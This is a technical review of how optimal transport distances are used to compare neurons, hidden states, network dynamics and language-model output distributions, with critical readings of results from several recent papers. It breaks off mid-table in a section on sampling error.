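Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, made a much smaller change. Many modern language models use smooth nonlinearities that, unlike ReLU, let some negative values through. Kong and colleagues set negative values to zero just before the nonlinearity, but only in the 1% of neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

As a control, they did the same to the lowest-scoring neurons, increasing the number until the model was equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This took between 20% and 50% of all neurons. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. BLiMP and TSE test whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The last column averages eight tests of reasoning, comprehension and truthfulness.

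| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Highest 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Highest 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Lowest 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Highest 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Lowest 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

Changing a random 1% of neurons lowered the grammar scores by at most 0.3 points. In Llama and Mistral, changing the highest-scoring neurons lowered TSE accuracy to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%, but the control did more damage on the other tests. This is good evidence that these neurons have a special role in grammar in those two models. In Qwen, changing the highest-scoring neurons did slightly more damage than the control on every measure, so the contrast is much weaker.

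Kong and colleagues used the Jaccard index (1 minus the Jaccard distance) to compare the top 1% of neurons by transport distance with the top 1% by other measures. Across Llama's layers, the index was 0.67 to 0.83 for mapping difficulty, 0.24 to 0.53 for skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and 0.08 to 0.28 for kurtosis, which is sensitive to extreme values. Transport distance is therefore not just a substitute for skewness or kurtosis. But selecting neurons directly by mapping difficulty gave the same pattern of damage, so the result does not depend on transport. The main advantage of transport distance is that it needs only a neuron's outputs, not its inputs.

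### Hidden states in correct and incorrect reasoning

A hidden state has thousands of coordinates instead of one, so sorting no longer solves the transport problem. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses transport between sets of hidden states to train models on mathematics and programming. During training, a model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic checker marks each final answer. The standard method, GRPO, then rewards or penalizes every token of an attempt equally, even if the reasoning went wrong only near the end.

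Chen and colleagues want to give more weight to the tokens where right and wrong attempts differ, without asking anyone to mark individual steps:

1. They cut each attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, starting a new span every 25 tokens.
2. They treat each span as a set of hidden states from the model's last layer, with equal mass on each token. The ground metric is Euclidean distance, and Sinkhorn's algorithm approximates $W_1$.
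3. For each span in a correct attempt, they find the distance to the closest span in any incorrect attempt, and vice versa.
4. They multiply each token's reward or penalty by the largest distance among the spans that contain it, after dividing all distances by the average length of a hidden state.

To check that the distance tracks the quality of the reasoning, Chen and colleagues stopped attempts at various points and had the model finish each one 16 times. Averaged over problems, the success rate fell as the attempt went on while the distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Much of this correlation comes from position, since both quantities drift as an attempt gets longer. When they compared only spans at similar positions, the correlation was between −0.06 and −0.23. A better test is whether the two quantities change together within a single attempt. Where the success rate changed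 by at least one completion in 16, the correlation between the two changes was −0.42.

The distance is also far from zero before attempts diverge. It averaged about 0.67 in the first quarter of positions and 0.75 in the last. Chen and colleagues prove that spans after a divergence are farther apart on average than spans before it if the true difference between the distributions is more than twice the sampling noise. The small rise from a high starting point suggests this condition is not easy to meet.

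Training with these weights raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 1.2 to 1.5 points over GRPO on three models. (The paper prints a gain of 1.6 for one model, but the five individual scores give 1.2.) On programming tests, the gains were 0.6 to 1.1 points. These gains are small. The paper also reports, for each run, the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions themselves, although it does so for every method.

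The most useful experiment for choosing a distance replaced $W_1$ with three alternatives and left everything else unchanged:

- Chamfer distance matches each hidden state to its nearest neighbour in the other span, so several can share the same match, as in semi-matching.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity of hidden states within each span with the average similarity between spans.
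- Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two spans' average hidden states.

Transport had the highest peak accuracy, but Chamfer distance and MMD were close behind, so the results give little reason to prefer transport to either. All three beat GRPO, which reached 48.8%, while cosine distance was slightly lower at 48.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works because it compares whole distributions. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because cosine distance also discards the length of the average hidden state. Euclidean distance between the averages would be a fairer test, especially since Cao and colleagues found that average positions did almost as well as transport for matching sparse autoencoder latents.

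### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Distances between hidden states within each network are meaningful even when the two networks have no common coordinates. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the distances within one network with those within the other.

Let $D_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one network, and $D'_{kl}$ the distance between items $k$ and $l$ in the other. The problem is to find

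$$\min_P\ \sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2P_{ik}\,P_{jl},$$

where the transport plan $P$ has fixed marginals, as before. If the plan sends $i$ to $k$ and $j$ to $l$, it pays for the difference between the two distances. The plan is therefore cheap if it sends items that are close together in one network to items that are close together in the other. Many papers report this minimum directly, while its square root satisfies the triangle inequality.

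The three photographs from the start provide an example. Here each photograph is a row of the response table, and the distances between rows are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and truck | 2.83 | 3 |
| Cat and truck | 3.61 | 3.74 |

Each photograph has mass 1/3. The sum counts each pair twice, with weight 1/9 each time, so matching every photograph to itself costs $\tfrac29(0^2+0.17^2+0.14^2)\approx0.011$. Swapping the cat and the dog costs 0.27. Every one-to-one matching of three points pairs the sides of one triangle with the sides of the other, and the cost is lowest when the sides are paired in order of length, which here matches each photograph to itself. Splitting the mass can't reduce the cost, because both sets of distances are Euclidean and all the masses are equal. The transport plan therefore recovers the correct matching without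 any labels.

Now suppose that, in both networks, the cat and the dog are at distance 1 from each other and at distance 3 from the truck. Matching every photograph to itself preserves all the distances, and so does swapping the cat and the dog, because they are equally far from the truck. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is correctly 0, but an optimal plan may now match the cat to the dog.

The symmetric triangle also shows why this problem is harder to solve than ordinary transport. In ordinary transport, a blend of two optimal plans is always optimal. Here, an equal blend of the two perfect plans splits the cat's mass and the dog's mass evenly between the cat and the dog, and has a cost of 0.22. Because worse plans lie between the two perfect ones, a solver that improves its plan step by step can get stuck at a poor solution. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov--Wasserstein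 Learning* (2026) avoids searching for a matching by repeatedly sampling a few points from each side, listing the distances among them, and using ordinary transport to compare the two collections of lists. With two points per sample, this is the same as comparing histograms of distances.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is unchanged if we rotate, reflect or shift one network's hidden states, or reorder its units. It is also unchanged if we reorder the inputs, which can hide differences between the networks. Suppose one network places the cat near the dog and the truck far from both, while the other places the dog near the truck and the cat far from both. If the three photographs form triangles of the same shape and size in both networks, the distance is 0, even though each network places a different pair close together. CKA and RSA would detect this difference because they match the two networks'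 responses to each photograph, whereas Gromov-Wasserstein ignores this pairing even when it is known.

### Finding sub-networks inside a model

*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) uses this distance to divide a network into groups of similar layers. The paper treats a large distance between neighbouring layers as the start of a new stage in the network's computation.

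They first tested the method on a transformer with one block trained for each of three steps, which compute $c_1=(a+b)\bmod 59$, $c_2=(c_1+b)\bmod 31$, and $c=(c_2+b)\bmod 17$. They measured the distance from each result to 93 places in the network. The closest place to $c_1$ was the output of the first block, at 0.02, and the closest to $c_2$ was the output of the second block, at 0.03. The method did not single out a place for $c$, because nine places were about equally close, at 0.04, including the outputs of both the second and third blocks.

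The distances between the 12 blocks of the language model BERT were small before it was fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. After fine-tuning, a clustering algorithm separated blocks 1 to 8 from blocks 9 to 12. This agrees with earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's later blocks.

Every layer in these tests processed the same inputs, so the layers could also be compared with CKA. Gao and colleagues found that CKA showed similar groups in BERT, with more variation inside each group. They judged the Gromov-Wasserstein groups to be clearer, both in BERT and in a small image classifier, but mostly by looking at plots. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also compared the two measures, using 256 passages of text per model, and found a strong negative correlation between CKA similarity and Gromov-Wasserstein distance. For layers of one model, then, CKA seems to give similar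 results with less computation.

Differences in scale can also make layers appear to form groups. Doubling every activation in a layer doubles all its internal distances, which changes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance even though the layer holds the same information. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* avoids this by dividing each layer's distances by their average. In the BERT experiment, the histograms of distances also began to differ at block 9, so a change in scale may explain part of the division.

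### Aligning people and models without labels

Discarding the pairing is more useful when testing whether geometry alone can recover it. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested this with people and image models in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, using photographs of 1,854 objects. They estimated how dissimilar people find each pair of objects from 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three. For each model, they used the cosine distances between the photographs' representations in its final layer.

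They then found a Gromov-Wasserstein plan between the people's dissimilarities and each model's, and counted how often the plan sent the most mass from an object to that same object. A random guess would be right about 0.05% of the time. They also counted how often the most mass went to an object in the same category, such as food or vehicles. The match rates in the table are for the best models of each type, using the plan with the lowest cost. The RSA correlations are typical values, excluding models trained to fill in hidden parts of images, which scored much lower.

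| Training | RSA correlation | Same object | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Images with class labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images only, then class labels | about 0.45 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images only | about 0.4 | chance | chance, about 15% |

RSA barely distinguishes models trained with class labels from models trained on images alone, but the unlabelled matching separates them clearly. The best result came from a CLIP model, which matched 26.2% of objects correctly. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps models learn the kind of fine distinctions people make. The models also differ in their training images, so language may not be the only cause.

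A failed match is harder to interpret, because the plan with the lowest cost can miss a correspondence that exists. When Takahashi and colleagues used the lowest-cost plan, several models trained with captions or labels matched objects only at chance level. But they computed 500 plans for each model, and the best of these usually matched around 10% of objects correctly. Choosing the best plan requires the labels, so the match is no longer unlabelled. For models trained on images alone, even the best plan matched at most 1.46% of objects correctly.

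In a separate clustering test, those image-only models still grouped objects into categories about as well as models trained with class labels, at least when their training compared different views of images. This structure did not show up in the lowest-cost plans, and the symmetric triangle suggests why. If several categories form similar clusters at similar distances from one another, swapping whole clusters barely raises the plan's cost, so a plan can mismatch nearly every object even though both sides have the same categories. A low matching rate is therefore weak evidence against shared structure, even though a high rate is strong evidence for it.

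### Noisy responses that unfold over time

So far, each response has been a single point. But brains and some artificial networks respond over many steps, so each response is a trajectory, a list of the network's activity at every step. Their responses also vary when the same input is repeated. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) defines a transport distance between two such networks.

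The simplest approach is to average each network's trajectories and compare the averages, for example by Procrustes distance. This can miss how a network works. Suppose one neuron starts at 1 and keeps its previous value at each step, with a little noise. Another does not keep its previous value, but receives an input of 1 at each step, with the same amount of noise. Both average 1 at every step, but the noise accumulates in the first neuron, so its responses spread out over time.

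Comparing the spread at each step would reveal this difference. Stochastic shape distance, an earlier method, does this by comparing the two networks' means and covariances. But if we increase the noise in the neuron without memory at the right rate, the spreads match too. The neurons still differ in how their values are related over time: the neuron with memory stays high if it is already high, while the other neuron's value at one step gives no information about the next. A distance has to compare whole trajectories to detect this.

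Ordinary transport between whole trajectories can still miss an important difference in when a neuron's final position becomes predictable. Neuron X moves to 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability at step 1, then to 1 or −1 on the same side at step 2. Neuron Y stays at 0 at step 1, then jumps to 1 or −1 with equal probability at step 2. X's final position is therefore predictable after step 1, while Y's is not. Ordinary transport pairs the trajectories that end in the same place, and these differ only by 0.1 at step 1, so $W_2$ is just 0.1.

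Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore require the transport plan to be causal, meaning that the pairing up to a given step can depend only on what has happened by then. At step 1, X's position already shows where it will end, but Y's doesn't, so the pairing can't depend on which way Y will jump. Half of the pairs end on opposite sides, at distance 2. The average squared cost is $0.1^2+\tfrac12\cdot2^2=2.01$, and the distance is 1.42 instead of 0.1.

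The paper gives a similar example in which the final positions follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and X's first step has standard deviation $\epsilon$. It states the causal distance as $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}$, but its definition gives $\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}$, because the two final positions are independent and each contributes $\sigma^2$. The conclusion is the same either way, since the ordinary distance is only $\epsilon$.

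For larger networks, the method describes each trajectory as an average path plus accumulated noise. A matrix $L$ records how the noise from each step affects the activity at that step and later ones. With equal weight on averages and noise, the squared distance is

$$\min_Q\Big\{\sum_t\|m_x(t)-Q\,m_y(t)\|^2+\min_{R_1,\dots,R_T}\big\|L_x-L_{Qy}\,\mathrm{diag}(R_1,\dots,R_T)\big\|_F^2\Big\}.$$

Here $m_x(t)$ and $m_y(t)$ are the average responses at step $t$. The rotation or reflection $Q$ aligns the second network's coordinates with the first's and is the same at every step. $L_{Qy}$ is the second network's noise matrix after this alignment. The formula enforces causality by letting each $R_t$ rotate the noise within step $t$ but not mix noise between steps. Ordinary $W_2$ between Gaussian trajectories would allow such mixing, so it is never larger than this causal distance.

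In a simulation of the motor cortex, one network prepared a movement before making it, and the other produced it without preparation. As the preparatory activity became weaker, Procrustes distance and stochastic shape distance between the networks fell to zero. The causal distance levelled off above zero because even weak preparatory activity predicts the coming movement. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares fitted rules for how activity changes from step to step, also distinguished the two networks. However, it does not distinguish networks that differ only in noise level, and its results depend on two settings that the user must choose.

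Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into an image over many steps. They gave both versions ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", and generated 60 trajectories at a time. The average trajectories decoded into images that looked almost the same for every prompt, so Procrustes distance showed no clear structure. The causal distance was smaller between runs with the same prompt than between runs with different prompts, and its pattern was similar in both versions of the model. Stochastic shape distance, which ignores the links between steps, also showed both results. So far, the evidence that causality matters therefore comes from constructed examples rather than a trained network.

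The formula also uses only averages and covariances, so it gives a distance of zero between a neuron that only takes the values 1 and −1 and one whose values follow a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Sawmya and colleagues' score for single neurons would separate the two, giving 0.54 for the first and 0 for the second.

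## Output distributions over tokens and strings

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When researchers delete part of a prompt or alter a hidden state, they often measure the effect by how much this distribution changes, usually with KL divergence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses KL divergence and two entropy measures to test how sensitive eight models' responses are to individual tokens. The distributions before and after the change cover the same vocabulary, so their tokens don't need to be matched, and optimal transport is worth the extra work only if some tokens are closer together than others.

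### The case for a ground metric on tokens

Suppose a model is describing a picture of a cat, and two interventions each move 0.3 of the probability away from "cat". In the ground metric, "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart, and "table" is 1 away from both.

| | cat | kitten | table | KL from original | Total variation | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
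| Intervention A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Intervention B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Swapping the labels "kitten" and "table" turns A's output distribution into B's and leaves the original distribution unchanged, so any f-divergence from the original has the same value for both interventions. But B matters much more to anyone who wants to know whether the model still recognizes the animal.

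An early use of this idea was in attribution. *GiLOT* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes each input token in turn and uses transport to measure how much the distribution over all the sequences the model could generate changes, taking token similarity into account. On Llama models and their fine-tuned versions, it beat existing methods on several measures of faithfulness. This result doesn't by itself show how much the token similarities contributed.

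### A test in training

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, make the same argument about training, with their own example of a cat, a kitten and a table. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, so training maximizes the average of

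$$r(x,y)-\beta\sum_n D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n}),\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_{<n}$ is the response before token $n$, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the next-token distributions of the trained model and the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ is usually the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference. Na and colleagues replace this divergence with an entropically regularized transport cost. Their ground metric is the Euclidean distance between the reference model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at its input.

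Training needs a penalty for each token that the model produces. With transport, the penalty is the dual variable for mass leaving that token in Kantorovich's problem, and Sinkhorn's algorithm provides it. To save computation, the method keeps roughly the 128 most likely tokens under each model and pools the rest. For each token, it stores distances to only 512 near neighbours and treats all other distances as infinite. Training takes about 2.5% longer than with KL.

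The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred responses from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with each penalty over responses from the same model trained with the usual KL penalty. Each percentage comes from five samples of 50 prompts. The last column gives scores on MT-Bench, a general conversation test that GPT-4 also grades.

| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
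| Transport | 60.8% | 61.6% | 4.27 |
| Chi-squared | 54.0% | 34.4% | 4.14 |
| Alpha-divergence | 30.4% | 52.4% | 4.26 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 20.4% | 42.4% | 4.20 |
| Total variation | 5.2% | 37.6% | 4.07 |
| KL, opposite direction | 4.0% | 56.4% | 4.25 |
| KL, usual direction | – | – | 4.00 |

The comparison with the usual KL penalty is the informative one. Transport's win rate against KL was lower for two other models, at 53.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma on summaries and 56.0% for a small Qwen model on dialogue. On programming problems, a model trained with transport solved 8.8% at the first attempt, compared with 8.3% for one trained with KL.

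The five alternative divergences are weak baselines, because their penalties can push the model the wrong way. The training algorithm treats each penalty as a fixed reward. Suppose the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Under the paper's formula, the total variation penalty is 0.19 for the first token and 0.75 for the second. The average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.3, which is the correct total variation, but training discourages the second token, which is already too rare. The other four divergences have the same fault in this example, while the usual KL penalty and the transport penalty push the model back towards the reference.

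Total variation is optimal transport under the 0/1 metric, so its poor results look like evidence that the embeddings help. A fair control would use Na and colleagues' own method with the 0/1 metric, or with the embeddings shuffled among the tokens.

They did vary the metric within narrower limits. On summaries, switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raised the win rate from 60.8% to 64.4%, and taking the embeddings from the larger Gemma gave 55.6%. Transport therefore beat KL under all three metrics, though all three rely on Gemma's embeddings. Halving the number of Sinkhorn iterations from ten to five had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate to 32.8%.

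Na and colleagues also tested whether the transport penalty tracks meaning by comparing it and the KL penalty with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Responses with smaller transport penalties tended to be closer in meaning to the reference model's responses, with correlations of 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. All four correlations are weak, and the two penalties mostly agree in practice, with a correlation of 0.92 during training.

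### The case for Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding which sentence of a supplied document a model used in its answer. The method deletes one sentence at a time, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new next-token distributions at every position of the original response, and adds up the results. It treats the sentence with the highest total as the source. In an example about when a member of the pop group Ratata was born, the sentence with the birth date scores 18.64, and the runner-up scores 0.24.

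They measured how often this procedure finds the sentence that human annotators marked, on three question-answering datasets and four models. It was more accurate than three existing methods, by over 10% on average. They also replaced Jensen-Shannon divergence with KL divergence, total variation, transport and maximum mean discrepancy in turn. Jensen-Shannon divergence had the best trade-off between accuracy and computation on all three datasets. Transport needs far more computation, so its worse trade-off doesn't show that it is less accurate.

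The rest of their case against transport is argument. Qwen2's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and no standard distance between them, so any ground metric adds an assumption that has nothing to do with the model's probabilities. They consider three candidates:

- Token-level Hamming distance charges the same for replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" as for replacing it with "Party".
- Edit distance between characters reflects spelling. With insertions and deletions only, "Paris" is 4 edits from "Party" and 9 from "Lyon".
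- Cosine distance between embeddings reflects a fixed similarity between tokens, although a token's meaning inside a transformer depends on its position and layer. Cosine distances also tend to bunch together and blur the senses of a word.

A separate cost matrix for every layer and position would address the last problem, but Li and colleagues consider this circular and think it would take too much computation. They expect the ground metric to largely determine the result, and warn that the regularization strength and the number of Sinkhorn iterations can also change how the sentences rank.

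A small example supports them. Suppose deleting sentence A moves probability from "Paris" to "Lyon", and deleting sentence B moves it from "Paris" to "Party":

| | Paris | Lyon | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Without A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Without B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the embedding cost, let "Paris" be at distance 0.3 from "Lyon" and 1 from "Party".

| Measure | Deleting A | Deleting B |
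|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.107 | 0.066 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Transport, edit distance | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Transport, embedding distance | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Only deleting A changes the most likely answer, but the embedding cost ranks B first because it treats one French city as a near substitute for another. That assumption is bad for a question about the capital of France, though it would suit a researcher who wanted to know which sentence makes the model answer with a city. The same issue arises with "cat" and "kitten", which a vet asking the animal's age would not accept as near-synonyms.

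Li and colleagues don't report rankings under two different ground metrics, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice. They also expect transport to agree less well with the model's behaviour. They measure behaviour with "semantic gain", which records whether a layer moves the model's leading token closer to the token in the response. Closeness here is the cosine between fixed token vectors, the kind of similarity they reject as a ground cost.

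One argument against total variation, that it is too coarse, also counts against Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.52, 0.43, 0.05). Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second gives (0.52, 0.48, 0) and leaves the most likely token the same. Moving 0.05 from the first to the second gives (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) and changes the most likely token. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.026 bits for the first change and 0.002 bits for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Optimal transport ranks them correctly only if the first token is further from the second than the third is. A researcher who cares about which token is chosen should check directly whether it changes.

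### Distances between token numbers

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, make a narrower objection. They train models on mathematics problems, updating them only at the 10% of positions where a response's next-token distribution differs most from the average over several attempts. The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with different ways of choosing these positions.

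| How they chose positions | Solved at first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 66.2% | 85.3% |
| Random choice | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| Transport | 60.9% | 82.9% |
| KL divergence | 58.6% | 81.4% |

Feng and colleagues attribute transport's poor result to its ground metric, which they describe as the distance between token indices and call "often semantically meaningless". They are right about indices, because a token's index is just its number in the vocabulary list. If "cat" were token 100, "table" token 101 and "kitten" token 50,000, moving probability from "cat" to "table" would add far less to the transport distance than moving it to "kitten".

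The objection doesn't apply to embedding costs, because renumbering the vocabulary doesn't change them. Feng and colleagues also suggest that closeness between embeddings is irrelevant to where reasoning branches, but this experiment doesn't test that claim. The differences in score are also hard to interpret. Random choice beat both transport and KL, and the paper gives two scores for ordinary training on all positions, 61.5% in one table and 57.5% in another. That gap is larger than Jensen-Shannon divergence's lead over random choice.

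### From single tokens to whole continuations

For single tokens, Hamming distance is the 0/1 metric, so optimal transport with the token-level Hamming cost that Li and colleagues list gives the same result as total variation but takes more computation. The results can differ when the items are strings.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, then gives a 20-token explanation that depends only on the first word. An intervention changes the split to 50:50 but leaves both explanations unchanged. The two full answers differ at all 21 positions.

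| Measure | Next tokens, added up along a response | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hamming transport | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The next-token distributions differ only at the first word. Once that word is fixed, the model continues in the same way with or without the intervention. Next-token comparisons are enough to compute the KL divergence between whole responses, which always equals the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the original model's responses. Optimal transport has no equivalent rule, and in this case a tenth of the probability mass has to move from one full answer to the other, which changes 21 tokens.

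Whether 2.1 is a better answer than 0.1 depends on the purpose. The 2.1 is the average number of tokens that have to change, so it reflects how much text the intervention affects. But it would double if the explanations were twice as long, even if the decision between "Yes" and "No" changed by the same amount. The training penalty of Na and colleagues and the attribution score of Li and colleagues both add up next-token comparisons along a given response, so neither tests transport between whole continuations.

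### A metric that favours early symbols

Loomis and Crutchfield (2022), in *Exploring Predictive States via Cantor Embeddings and Wasserstein Distance*, compare whole continuations, but for symbol sequences from mathematical processes, not for language models. Two histories of such a process are equivalent if they lead to the same distribution over futures. They compute the Wasserstein distance between the future distributions of different histories, then use clustering and low-dimensional maps to reveal the structure of the process. The processes range from simple hidden Markov models to grammars with infinitely many states.

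Their ground metric comes from the Cantor set, a fractal on the line. In the standard construction for strings of bits, a 1 in position $k$ adds $2/3^k$ to the string's coordinate. The distance between two strings is the difference between their coordinates, so an early difference counts for far more than a late one:

| Pair of strings | Hamming distance | Cantor distance |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 1 | 0.07 |
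| 000 and 011 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 000 and 100 | 1 | 0.67 |

The Hamming distance is the same for the first and last pairs, while the Cantor distance is nine times as large for the last pair. The string 100 is closer to 000 than 011 is under the Hamming distance, but farther away under the Cantor distance. Under the Cantor distance, two strings that share their first symbol are always closer together than two that don't.

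The choice of metric can change the transport plan as well as its cost. Suppose one history leads to 0000 or 1111, and another leads to 1000 or 0111, each with probability 1/2. The optimal plan under Hamming distance matches 0000 with 1000, because only one bit differs. Under the Cantor distance, it matches 0000 with 0111, because they begin with the same bit. A researcher who used these plans to decide which predicted futures correspond would draw opposite conclusions.

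Favouring early symbols makes sense for forecasting and keeps distances finite for infinite futures. Placing strings on a line also lets transport be computed by sorting. But the same weighting would be a poor fit for a language model that reasons before it answers. A different bit in position 20 changes the coordinate by less than a billionth, so reversing the final answer would barely change the distance. With words instead of bits, a one-dimensional embedding would also have to order the tokens, which brings back the problem with token indices.

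### Testing whether the metric drives the result

No ground metric on tokens suits every question, and f-divergences don't avoid the problem, because they treat every pair of different tokens alike. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that attribution scores have no interpretation apart from the question they answer. For example, if we ask which input token explains the meaning of "noir" in a translation, the answer should be "black". Attributing "noir" to the words the model has already written can also be correct, but it answers a different question.

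A researcher can meet the objection by stating the ground metric in advance, with the reason it suits the question, and then reporting whether the finding survives a change of metric. The finding should be something specific, such as which sentence ranks first, because the distances themselves will change with the units. Three alternatives are worth running:

- **The 0/1 metric.** If the finding survives, it does not depend on which tokens are similar, and total variation would have been enough.
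- **A metric from another source**, such as human judgements of which answers are equivalent. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance between the same embeddings is a weaker test, because both inherit the same errors.
- **The original distances shuffled among the tokens.** If the finding survives many shuffles, the claimed similarities between tokens cannot explain it.

A finding that does not hold under the 0/1 metric can still be sound, because the reason to use transport is to detect differences that total variation misses. But such a finding concerns a particular kind of similarity, and the researcher should describe it that way. In the Paris example, sentence B ranks first only under the embedding distance, so the researcher should report that B matters most for keeping the answer a city.

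The check matters most when the leading scores are close. A change of metric is unlikely to overturn the Ratata result, where the scores were 18.64 and 0.24. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, about the home city of a grocery company, the top two sentences score 6.73 and 6.14, so a different metric could easily reverse their order.

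## Sample size, computation and stability

Researchers estimate transport distances from samples, often with approximate solvers and noisy costs. Each of these can reverse a close ranking, as can a change of ground metric.

### Two samples from one distribution

Suppose we draw two samples of hidden states from the same distribution. The true distance is zero, but the samples contain different points, so the transport plan has to move almost every point in one to match it with a point in the other. The estimated distance is therefore positive, and it can be large.

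The sampling error of a Wasserstein distance depends on the number of dimensions. If $N$ points fill a $d$-dimensional cube, each point's share of the volume is a cube with sides proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, and the distance to the nearest partner shrinks at the same rate. Increasing $N$ from 1 to 1,000 reduces this distance to a tenth in three dimensions, to about half in ten, and only to 93% in a hundred. Cao and colleagues list the typical error as $N^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $N^{-1/2}\log N$ in two and $N^{-1/d}$ in more than two. Halving the error in ten dimensions therefore takes about 1,000 times as many points.

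A layer can have thousands of units, but its hidden states usually vary in fewer directions, and the rate depends on this smaller effective dimension. The relevant $N$ can also be smaller than the number of tokens searched. Cao and colleagues searched 1.28 million tokens of text for Gemma, but each latent's distribution contains only the 500 tokens on which that latent fired most strongly.

Binary codes have the same problem. Suppose two samples each contain 1,000 codes, and each code is made of 100 fair coin tosses. The Hamming distance between a code in one sample and a code in the other has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The smallest of 1,000 such distances is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a code's nearest partner in the other sample is still about 34 bits away. The transport cost is at least as high, because several codes may have the same nearest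 partner and cannot all be fully matched to it. With a million codes in each sample, the nearest partner is still about 26 bits away.

This could badly distort the globalness score of Hill and colleagues, which uses Hamming distance for selected features. With 100 features, explanations spread evenly over all codes should score 0, and a single repeated explanation scores 50. If we estimated the order-1 score of the evenly spread explanations from 1,000 explanations and 1,000 random baseline codes, it would be at least 0.68 after dividing by 50.

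Divergences have the same problem, because the two samples of codes almost certainly share no codes. The total variation between them is therefore 1, and the KL divergence is infinite.

### Comparing against a split of the same data

The error appears even when both samples come from the same source, so we can measure it by splitting one source's data at random and computing the distance between the two parts. A distance between sources is evidence of a difference only if it exceeds this baseline.

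Distances should be compared only when they are computed from samples of the same size. If we split 1,000 codes into halves of 500, the nearest partner is about 35 bits away instead of 34. Comparing the distance between these halves with the distance between two full samples of 1,000 would therefore make different sources look more alike than two halves of the same source. A fair comparison uses 500 codes in every sample.

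A permutation test turns the baseline into a significance test. We pool the two samples, divide the pool at random many times, and count how often the resulting distance is at least as large as the original one. Tokens from one document resemble one another, so the test should shuffle whole documents.

The baseline can show that a difference exists, but subtracting it doesn't give the size of the difference. Suppose a second source produces 100-bit codes in which each bit is on 60% of the time. Its true Hamming transport distance from the fair source is 10. With 1,000 codes per sample, the nearest partners are at these distances:

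| Samples compared | True distance | Nearest partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and fair | 0 | about 34 |
| Biased and biased | 0 | about 32 |
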